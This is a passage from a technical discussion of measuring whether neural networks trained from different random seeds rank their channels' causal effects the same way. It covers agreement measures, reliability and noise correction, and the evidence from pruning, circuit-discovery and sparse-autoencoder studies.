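The next table shows how the measures respond to four changes in a ranking of 64 channels.

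| Change | Spearman | Kendall | Top-8 overlap | Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first channel drops to last | 0.91 | 0.94 | 7 of 8 | 0.74 |
| Each successive group of three reverses its order | 0.996 | 0.94 | 7 of 8 | 0.79 |
| The top 8 reverse their order | 0.996 | 0.97 | 8 of 8 | 0.59 |
| The bottom 32 reverse their order | 0.75 | 0.51 | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one long fall lowers it more than many short moves. Kendall's correlation is the same for the first two changes, because each reverses 63 of the 2,016 pairs. Both give the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, which is a drawback here because the order of the lower half is often mostly noise. Top-8 overlap ignores order within the top eight, but a fall from eighth to ninth lowers it as much as a fall from eighth to last. Rank-biased overlap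 has no such cutoff, though its value depends heavily on $p$. I would report Spearman's correlation for the whole layer and one of the overlap measures for the top.

Ties can inflate any of these measures. If a program renumbers B's channels to match A's and then breaks ties by channel number, tied channels appear in the same order in both lists. Corsi and Urbano found the same inflation in search results when ties were broken by document number. They derive a version of rank-biased overlap that equals the average over every possible order of the tied items. For Spearman's correlation, the average ranks described earlier are enough to avoid the problem.

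### Agreement by chance

Kendall's correlation averages 0 for unrelated rankings, as Spearman's does. With 64 channels its standard deviation is 0.09, a little below Spearman's 0.13.

The overlap measures have a chance level above 0. Two random top-$k$ sets out of $K$ channels share $k^2/K$ channels on average, because each channel in one set has a probability of $k/K$ of being in the other. With 64 channels, two random top-8 sets therefore share one channel on average. They share three or more about 5 per cent of the time, and four or more about 0.6 per cent of the time. Two random top-32 sets share 16 channels on average, so an overlap of 50 per cent between top-32 sets is no evidence of agreement. For rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.9$, the chance level is about 0.16.

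One can rescale the overlap so that chance is 0 and full agreement is 1. If two top-8 sets share five channels and would share one on average by chance, the rescaled value is $(5-1)/(8-1)$, or 0.57.

These chance levels assume that every channel is equally likely to reach the top. If a ranking covers several layers and both top-8 sets come entirely from one layer of 16 channels, chance alone gives an overlap of four on average. Huang handled a similar problem by comparing the top five attention heads in GPT-2 small with two kinds of random sets. One kind was 1,000 sets drawn from all 144 heads, and the other was 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the top five. On held-out examples, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for the unrestricted sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones.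 No random set reached 0.412.

### Reliability as a ceiling

An agreement of 0.45 between two networks could mean that they rely on different channels, or that the effect scores are noisy. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, discussed how much accidental measurement errors affect the apparent correspondence between two series. Adding more networks doesn't solve the problem, because noise lowers the measured agreement in every comparison.

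A ranking's reliability is how well the rankings from two separate halves of the images agree, and it shows how much of the disagreement between rankings is due to noise. The channels have the same numbers in both halves, so they don't need to be matched. Huang measured reliability for the 144 heads, with 100 examples in each half, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Noise can hardly have affected that ranking, but patching effects on handwritten digits may be much less stable.

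The split has to be over images to show whether a measurement would repeat on new ones. Splitting the channels doesn't test this. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), for example, divides a network's features into two halves and tests whether both halves give the same pattern of distances between samples, which measures how widely the network spreads its information over its features.

Each half contains only half the images, so the split underestimates the reliability of a ranking based on all of them. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

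$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}.$$

For example, an agreement of 0.43 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.60 for the full set. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* gives another way to compute reliability, which is to subtract the mean squared standard error from the variance of the scores and divide the result by that variance. If the effect scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across channels and a typical standard error of 0.2, the reliability is $(0.25 - 0.04)/0.25 = 0.84$.

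Reliability limits the agreement we can expect between two networks' rankings. If network B is an exact copy of network A and both rankings have a reliability of 0.6, their rankings on separate images will agree at only about 0.6. When the reliabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$ differ, the most we can expect is $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. An observed agreement of 0.45 therefore indicates much more similarity when this maximum is 0.6 than when it is 1.

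### Correcting for noise

Dividing the observed agreement by the ceiling estimates what the agreement would be without noise:

$$r^*_{AB} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}.$$

With 0.45 observed and both reliabilities at 0.6, the corrected agreement is 0.75.

The correction assumes that the errors average zero, that they are unrelated to the true effects, and that the errors in A are unrelated to those in B. The last assumption fails if both networks are scored on the same images. One odd-looking 7 can shift the scores of matched channels in the same direction in both networks, which raises $r_{AB}$ even if the true effects don't agree. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) describes a similar problem with two scores for how difficult a training image is. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3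 raised the estimated agreement by 0.15.

Comparing opposite halves avoids this. If A1 is network A's ranking on the first half of the images, and A2, B1 and B2 are defined likewise, then

$$r^*_{AB} = \frac{\tfrac12\,(r_{A1,B2} + r_{A2,B1})}{\sqrt{r_{A1,A2}\; r_{B1,B2}}}.$$

Each correlation in this formula compares two rankings made from different images. All the rankings use half-sized sets, so the Spearman–Brown formula isn't needed. Li and Ni stress that the reliability must refer to the same number of repeated measurements as the correlation being corrected.

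The correction becomes erratic when the estimated reliabilities are low, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Li and Ni correlated their two difficulty scores within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using about 500 images per class. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the expected squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. The correction can also be inaccurate when a measure is moderately reliable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* describes a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

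Li and Ni propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds. In simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the estimate uncorrected 87 per cent of the time with 50 units (here, channels). With 500 units, its mean squared error was less than half that of the uncorrected estimate. A layer of 64 channels is much closer to the 50-unit case, so a ranking with low reliability needs more images before correction is worth trying.

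Even an acceptable correction can be very uncertain. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that the usual confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as known, and derives a wider one. In the example with 64 channels, the usual interval is about 0.75 ± 0.33 and the wider one is about 0.75 ± 0.36. Both include 1, so a single pair of networks with these figures could have identical true rankings. The formulas also assume roughly normal data, and effect scores often have a few extreme values. It is therefore best to report the observed agreement and both reliabilities with the corrected figure.

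### Why ranks need more caution

The correction treats each measurement as a true value plus an error unrelated to that value. This can be reasonable for effect scores, but it can't be exactly right for ranks. A channel whose true rank is first can only be measured as first or lower, so its error depends on its true rank. The same amount of noise also changes some parts of the ranking more than others. An error of 0.05 can reorder channels with effects near zero, but it won't displace a top channel that scores 2.0 when the next one scores 1.5.

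Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, note that there is little research on how measurement error affects rank correlations. Their correction uses the distribution of the underlying values and is accurate when the noise is small. In simulations, it removed 50 to 80 per cent of the bias. It began to improve accuracy at samples of about 100, and the gains became large at 1,000, which is more channels than most layers have.

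The simple formula is still a good approximation for Spearman's correlation in one standard case, where the effect scores are normally distributed with a true correlation of 0.75 between the networks and reliabilities of 0.6. The true Spearman correlation is then 0.73, and the formula returns 0.74. For Kendall's correlation, the true value is 0.54 but the formula returns 0.73, so it is unsuitable there. Psychologists apply the formula to Spearman correlations, for example in *The reliability paradox*, which compares people's scores on several tests of self-control. Top-k overlap has no equivalent formula, but one can report the overlap between networks next to each network's overlap with itself on separate images.

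### Comparisons that need no matching

Some comparisons between two networks don't require pairing their channels. For example, one can sort each network's absolute effect scores from largest to smallest and plot them against rank. A steep curve means that a few channels have most of the effect, and a flat one means that many channels have similar effects. Dividing each network's scores by their total removes differences in the scale of the logits.

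Two numbers summarise the curve. One is the share of the total effect held by the top channels, for example 70 per cent for the top 8. The other is the number of channels needed to reach a given share, such as half. Adding up single-channel scores can be misleading if channels compensate for one another. A more direct method is to overwrite the top channel, then the top two together, then the top three, and count how many it takes to move the logit difference halfway from its value on the base image to its value on the source image.

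Noise makes these curves look steeper than they are. If 64 channels had no effect and their scores were only normally distributed noise, the top 8 would still account for about 31 per cent of the total absolute score, compared with 12.5 per cent if all scores were equal. Choosing the order on one half of the images and measuring the effects on the other half avoids this.

Two networks can have matching curves but rely on different features. Suppose four channels in each network detect the same four features and have these effects on telling 7s from 1s.

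| Feature | Effect in run A | Effect in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Top bar | 3 | 0 |
| Slanted stem | 2 | 1 |
| Upright stem | 1 | 2 |
| Foot | 0 | 3 |

Sorted from largest to smallest, the channel effects are 3, 2, 1, 0 in both runs. In each run, the top channel has half of the total effect, and the top two are enough to reach 80 per cent. But the runs rank the matched channels in opposite orders, so Spearman's correlation is −1. Run A might misclassify a 7 with a faint top bar while run B classifies it correctly.

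The curves can also differ when the features are the same. Splitting a feature between two channels, as in the earlier top-bar example, makes a network's curve flatter. Comparing curves therefore shows how concentrated the effects are, but it can't replace matching.

### A full study

A study of whether seeds yield the same ranking could proceed as follows for the digit classifier.

1. Train ten networks on the same data from different seeds, and save a copy of each before training begins.
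2. Set aside three groups of images that the networks have not seen. One is for matching, and the other two are for scoring.
3. Choose the layer, the replacement values, the output, the measures of agreement and the lowest acceptable match quality before computing any effects.
4. Match the channels of every pair of networks on the matching images.
5. Compute effect scores for every network on the same image pairs, separately for each scoring group.
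6. Compute each network's reliability and the agreement between opposite scoring groups for each pair of networks.
7. Repeat the comparison with random matches and with the untrained copies.

With 250 image pairs in each scoring group, this takes 33,000 forward passes per network, or 660,000 for the ten trained networks and their untrained copies. Scoring all networks on the same images ensures that a difference between two networks isn't due to one of them getting easier 7s.

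Aligning two networks' features can greatly increase their measured correlation, but the alignment needs to be scored on images that weren't used to fit it. Li and Ni trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 from different seeds and compared the features that feed the final linear layer. When they paired features by index, the average correlation was 0.003. They then used half of the test images to find the rotation that best aligned one network's features with another's. On the other half, the correlation was 0.813, which overfitting can't explain because those images weren't used in the alignment. However, a rotation mixes features together, so the result shows that the networks share information, not that their individual channels correspond.

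For the random matches, one can shuffle network B's channels 1,000 times and recompute the agreement each time. A stricter version shuffles only among channels with similar average activity. Zeroing a very active channel tends to have a larger effect in any network, which could produce agreement between channels that have nothing else in common. If the real matches agree no more closely than these restricted shuffles, activity alone may explain the agreement.

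Pairs of untrained networks show how much agreement comes from the images, the architecture and the matching method. Their output weights are random, so the signs of the effects should agree only by chance. The sizes of the effects might still agree, because matched channels respond similarly to the images and a channel whose activation differs more between 7s and 1s tends to have a larger effect. Agreement between trained networks should clearly exceed this baseline.

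Comparing the rankings from a trained network and an untrained one is less informative. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that pure noise gives the lowest expected Spearman correlation unless the ranks are negatively related. A low correlation between the trained and untrained rankings could therefore mean that training changed which channels matter, or just that one of the rankings is noise. Checking the reliability of each ranking helps to distinguish these two explanations.

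### Splitting the variance

The same data can show how much of the variation in effect scores comes from channels, seeds and images. This requires a common numbering of channels, which comes from matching every network's channels to those of a single reference network. Dividing each network's scores by their standard deviation also helps, since otherwise a network with larger logits would appear to disagree with the rest.

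In an invented example, the channel scores have a total variance of 1. Differences between channels that recur in every seed account for 0.5, differences specific to one seed for 0.3, and noise from the choice of images for 0.2. The first two components persist when we rank the same network on new images, so the reliability is 0.8. Only the first persists across seeds, so two networks trained from different seeds and scored on separate images have an agreement of 0.5. Dividing by the reliability gives a corrected agreement of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

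With four times as many images, the noise falls to 0.05, reliability rises to 0.94, and the observed agreement rises to 0.59. The corrected agreement stays at 0.63 because more images can't remove the seed-specific component. Bad matches also add to that component, so it is an upper limit on how much the networks really differ.

More seeds do help if the aim is a ranking that holds for the training procedure in general. With image noise negligible, a single seed's ranking has a reliability of 0.63 across seeds. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, for the average of $K$ seeds, is

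$$r_K = \frac{K r_1}{1 + (K-1)\,r_1},$$

which gives 0.89 for five seeds. How many seeds one needs depends on the measure. Using eight seeds, Li and Ni estimated a single-seed reliability of 0.58 for one of their difficulty scores and 0.84 for the other. They had no need for matching, because a training image is the same image in every run.

### Pairs of networks are not independent

The 45 pairs formed from ten networks are not independent observations, because each network belongs to nine of them. One unusual seed therefore affects a fifth of the pairs. Li and Ni give the same warning about a corrected correlation that they recomputed in 12 ways from four seeds. The results ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, but the 12 versions share seeds, so this range is not an error bar.

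Suppose four of five networks agree with each other at 0.7, while the fifth agrees with each of them at 0.2. Six of the ten pairs then score 0.7 and four score 0.2, so the mean is 0.5. Mistakenly treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.08.

The *jackknife* respects the fact that only five networks exist. It leaves out one network at a time, together with all its pairs, and recomputes the mean. Leaving out the odd network gives 0.7, and leaving out any of the others gives 0.45. The standard error is then

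$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{5}\left[(0.7-0.5)^2 + 4\,(0.45-0.5)^2\right]} = 0.2,$$

which is about two and a half times the naive figure. One could also divide ten networks into five separate pairs, which gives five independent observations but discards the other 40 comparisons. Neither method accounts for the scoring images that all the networks share. To include that uncertainty, one can resample the images as well, using the same draw for every network.

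## What is known about stability across seeds

It is unknown whether different seeds yield the same ranking, because no published study appears to have trained convolutional networks from several seeds, matched their channels, and compared the effects of overwriting them. Pruning studies also do not seem to have compared the order in which matched channels can be removed. The indirect evidence comes from experiments that have no clear rule for matching channels, infer importance without intervening, or change the seed of the analysis but not the network.

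### The two closest experiments

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 from five seeds and compared patching effects across the runs. They scored attention heads by copying a head's output from one problem into another and measuring how far the logits moved towards the first problem's answer. The scores of the top five heads had standard deviations below 0.05 across the runs. They conclude that the task leads training to a repeatable solution.

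That conclusion depends on how heads were matched across seeds, and the paper gives no rule for this. The eight heads in a layer are as interchangeable as channels. If heads were paired by score, similar scores wouldn't show that they did the same thing. A standard deviation of 0.05 is also hard to interpret without the average score, since it would be small if the average were 1 but large if it were 0.1.

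Layers can be matched by number across seeds, unlike heads. In the trained networks, the heads with high scores were mostly in the early and late layers, and skipping the heads in layers 16 to 31 barely affected accuracy. An appendix describes a much larger inactive stretch, from about layer 4 to layer 44, so the boundaries are uncertain.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features by an explicit rule and intervened on them, but varied only the autoencoders' seeds and kept each network fixed. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two transformers that turn an image into a grid of vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five sparse autoencoders, each with 3,072 or 6,144 features, from different seeds on the activations of one layer. Li sampled 128 features from each autoencoder and found each one's partner in the other four by one-to-one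 matching on the features' directions, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

Li then removed a feature and, separately, its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. If these changes are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. Depending on the setting, between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, or when the second autoencoder had random directions. Chance therefore doesn't explain the matches, but in the worst setting most removals had no close equivalent in another run.

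A pass doesn't guarantee a similar rank. A partner whose effect has the same direction but half the size just passes, although halving an effect could lower a feature's rank considerably. Two effects of equal size at an angle of 60 degrees have an error of 1 and fail, even though they would tie in a ranking by size.

Li's results also show why similar directions aren't enough. Before the later layers process the change, the error between the two features' contributions is

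$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ measures how similarly they activate across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their activation strengths. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.67, well above the limit. A rule based on this error wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 1.3 per cent of a setting's pairs, compared with 3.4 per cent for a rule based only on the features' weights. This is some reason to match convolutional channels by their activations too.

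### What convolutional networks show

The largest relevant experiment with convolutional networks is by Morcos and colleagues, who trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They zeroed more and more channels in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. It fell more slowly in the five networks that generalised best than in the five that generalised worst. The 200 networks also seemed to fall into distinct groups, some much more sensitive to losing channels than others.

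This test doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. The networks differed in initial weights and data order, but Morcos and colleagues also varied the learning rate to get a wide range of generalisation. They trained another 192 networks, two for each of 96 settings, and comparing the two in each pair could show how much runs with the same settings differ. However, they used these networks to test whether sensitivity to channel removal predicts test accuracy, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between accuracy and the area under the removal curve.

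Removing channels in random order also doesn't show which ones matter. If three matched channels have effects of 4, 2 and 1 in one network and 2, 1 and 0.5 in another, their ranking is the same, although the first network is more sensitive. Two equally sensitive networks could have opposite channel rankings.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* measured the effect of removing individual units, but in one small fully connected digit classifier. Removing one of the 20 units in its first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Effects this far apart should be easy to rank reliably, so such networks would be a good place to test whether rankings stay the same across seeds.

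Pruning studies provide evidence about single weights. *Learning effective pruning at initialization from iterative pruning* (2024) found that importance scores on MNIST agreed better between runs with the same initial weights, and that different initial weights could lead to different subnetworks. If the study compared weights position by position, the arbitrary numbering of units could explain much of this difference.

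*Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) largely avoids the numbering problem by changing only the data order between runs. Some weights survived pruning in only some of the 30 runs, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that there may be no single best sparse network. But the pruning kept the largest weights, and the rescaling example showed that a weight's size can be a poor measure of its effect.

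*How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compared the overlap between the weights that survived pruning in different runs with the overlap expected by chance. The runs shared some of their randomness. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, every overlap in the first three rounds of pruning was outside the range expected by chance, but fewer were outside it in later rounds. With many weights, even a small excess is statistically significant. If two runs each keep 2,000 of 10,000 weights, they share 400 on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 16. Sharing 440 would be significant, but would raise the overlap only from 20 to 22 per cent.

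Other evidence suggests that initial weights can matter more than the training images. *RandomOut* (2016) reports that a small network, CraterCNN, learned almost identical filters when trained on different examples from the same seed, but drastically different filters when trained on the same examples from another seed. Part of this difference may be the same filters appearing in a different order, and the comparison didn't measure the filters' effects. The paper also reports that batch normalisation solved the problem in almost all cases, so the result may not apply to most later networks.

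Results for whole layers vary less between seeds. *Progressive Skeletonization* (2020) found that the share of weights pruned from each layer hardly changed between random initialisations. These methods prune before training, so the consistency comes largely from the architecture. Pooling channels from several layers could therefore inflate the agreement between seeds, as in the earlier example with two layers.

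The importance of input words also varies between seeds, even though the words are the same in every run and need no matching. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019) trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers from ten seeds. It ranked the words in each text by attention, the weight that the network gives each word when it combines them. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two sentiment classifiers were both confident and correct but attended to completely different words.

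If these percentages are Jaccard distances, the measure defined in the paper, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because two equally long lists with a distance of 40 to 60 per cent still share between 57 and 75 per cent of their words. Attention also doesn't measure the effect of an intervention, although Madhyastha and Jain saw similar patterns with gradients and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions around each example. The result shows that networks with similar accuracy can use different parts of an input, but not whether they rank matched channels differently.

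### How much the answer varies within one network

The reliability ceiling implies that some of the disagreement between networks would also appear between two analyses of the same network. The best measurements of this come from research on *circuits*, small sets of components and connections that largely reproduce a model's behaviour on a task.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept three trained language models fixed and varied the analysis. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. For gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When they resampled the examples 100 times and rebuilt the circuits from gradient estimates, the average Jaccard overlap between circuits was only 0.561.

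Variation between inputs doesn't necessarily make an average unstable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. Some of the instability probably arises when a program turns the scores into a circuit, because a slight change in a score can move a connection across the cutoff. Many of the circuits were also tiny. If two circuits of seven connections differ in one, they share six of eight distinct connections, an overlap of 0.75. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline connections could explain some of the variation.

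Three other studies also repeated the analysis of a fixed model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) varied the random seed when searching for a circuit in GPT-2 small. *CircuitSteer* (2026) redrew the examples used to find circuits for two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B. *Certified Circuits* (2026) used 40 seeds to repeat its analysis of image classification on ImageNet.

| Study | What changed between analyses | Overlap between selections |
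|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Resampled examples | 0.56 |
| *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* | Seed of the search | Mostly 0.5 to 0.7 |
| *CircuitSteer* | Choice of examples | 0.58 and 0.77 |
| *Certified Circuits* | Seed of the analysis | 0.97 |

The high figure for *Certified Circuits* comes from a stricter selection rule. Its method includes a component only if it is selected often enough across many random variations of the data, and leaves borderline cases undecided. Someone ranking channels could similarly report only those that stay in the top group when the images change.

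The top of a ranking is probably more stable than the rest in convolutional networks too. *CNNPruner* (2020) repeatedly calculated how much removing each filter changed the loss, and recorded how far the filter's rank moved between calculations. Filters with unstable ranks were often less important.

Even when a task needs only a few neurons, it may be hard to identify the same ones consistently. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) analysed the protein model ESM-3 with several random subsets of examples. About 3 per cent of the neurons in each layer were enough to recover most of the performance of the circuit the team had found, but they selected only 1.7 per cent of all neurons consistently across the subsets.

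Some variation between analyses comes from differences in the inputs rather than noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that prompts with different wording tend to activate different circuits. Similarly, two sets of digits handwritten in different styles could give different channel rankings for the same network.

### Three explanations for different rankings

Two networks may have learned the same features even if their rankings agree less than the reliability of each ranking allows. There are three explanations for this lower agreement, and we would expect a full study to find something different under each.

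| Explanation | Activations of matched channels | Effects of matched channels | Effects of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same features are in different channels | Strongly correlated | Agree once the matching is right | Matched groups have similar effects |
| The networks divide a shared subspace differently | Often weakly correlated | Agree poorly | Overwriting the whole shared subspace has similar effects |
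| The networks use different redundant solutions | Can be strongly correlated | Disagree even when the matches are good | Removing one network's top channels can make the other's more important |

Li and colleagues found in 2015 that many channels in early layers have close counterparts in another run, though these can be at different positions in the layer. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that matching two pruned networks directly by their weights failed to remove the loss barrier between them, but the reordering that aligned the original networks also worked for the pruned ones. This suggests that the surviving weights were in broadly corresponding places.

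Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence that important features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 of them on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the autoencoder's seed. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

They then removed stable features, which recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and unstable features, which recurred in at most 5 per cent. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more, even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable features were active at 0.18 per cent of positions on average and the stable ones at 0.44 per cent, so removing four times as many more than made up for their lower frequency. If convolutional channels behave similarly, the top of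 the ranking should vary less across seeds than the bottom.

**Two networks can divide the same subspace differently among their channels.** A *subspace* here is the set of patterns that weighted sums of a group of channels can produce. Suppose that network A has one channel for feature $f_1$ and another for $f_2$, and its output is $3f_1 + f_2$. Network B has one channel for the sum $s = f_1 + f_2$ and another for the difference $d = f_1 - f_2$. Its output is $2s + d$, so it computes the same function. If patching from a 7 raises both features by 1, the two channels in A have effects of 3 and 1. In B, $s$ rises by 2 and $d$ stays the same, so the effects are 4 and 0. Patching both channels has an effect of 4 in either network.

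The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found fit this explanation. They seldom recurred individually, but the subspace they formed in one run closely approximated the subspace formed in another. Similarly, the circuits in *CircuitSteer* shared only some of their connections when the examples changed, but the average directions computed from those circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 on the two behaviours.

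Studies differ widely in how many individual features recur across seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found less overlap between seeds as the number of features grew. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found unique counterparts for only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features. It used the same similarity threshold as Gerasimov and colleagues but required each feature in a pair to be the other's nearest neighbour. This stricter rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two results, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs.

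Properties of the whole set of features were much more consistent across seeds. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, the match rate changed in almost the same way for every pair of seeds as the researchers pruned the language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that 303 of an autoencoder's 512 features with one seed, and 293 with another, also appeared in all the larger autoencoders tested.

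However, these autoencoders all described activations from the same trained model. Separately trained networks might not share a subspace at all. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared convolutional networks trained from different initial weights and found that, by their measure of matching subspaces, the layers were less similar than commonly expected. *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* (2019) reports that the largest matching sets of neurons in its VGG and ResNet networks were tiny compared with the layers.

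This seems to conflict with Li and Ni's ResNet-18 experiment, in which a rotation greatly raised the correlation between two networks' final features. Both results may hold because the measures differ. A subspace match requires one set of neurons to reproduce another within a fixed error, whereas a high average correlation allows larger errors on individual neurons. The final features also feed the classifier directly, and training on the same labels may make them more alike than features in earlier layers.

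A network may have several ways to reach the same answer, and the seed may determine which one it relies on. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* found 12 circuits in GPT-2 small that reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well but shared only some of their connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found substantially different circuits by changing only the order in which a search considered the attention heads within each layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found signs of redundancy in its digit classifier, where removing two units together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

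These results show that one trained model can contain several sufficient circuits. They don't show that its channel ranking is unstable, because overwriting each channel separately in the intact network involves no search order. They also don't show that networks trained from different seeds learn different solutions. The text classifiers are the strongest hint that they do, since they gave the right answer while attending to different words, but attention only indirectly measures what they used.

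One could test this explanation on two digit classifiers whose channels match well but have different effects. The test would remove network A's top channels, as in the earlier test for backups, and check whether the channels that then rise in A's ranking match network B's top channels. If they match more often than they would under a random pairing of channels, A probably contains a backup for the solution that B normally uses.
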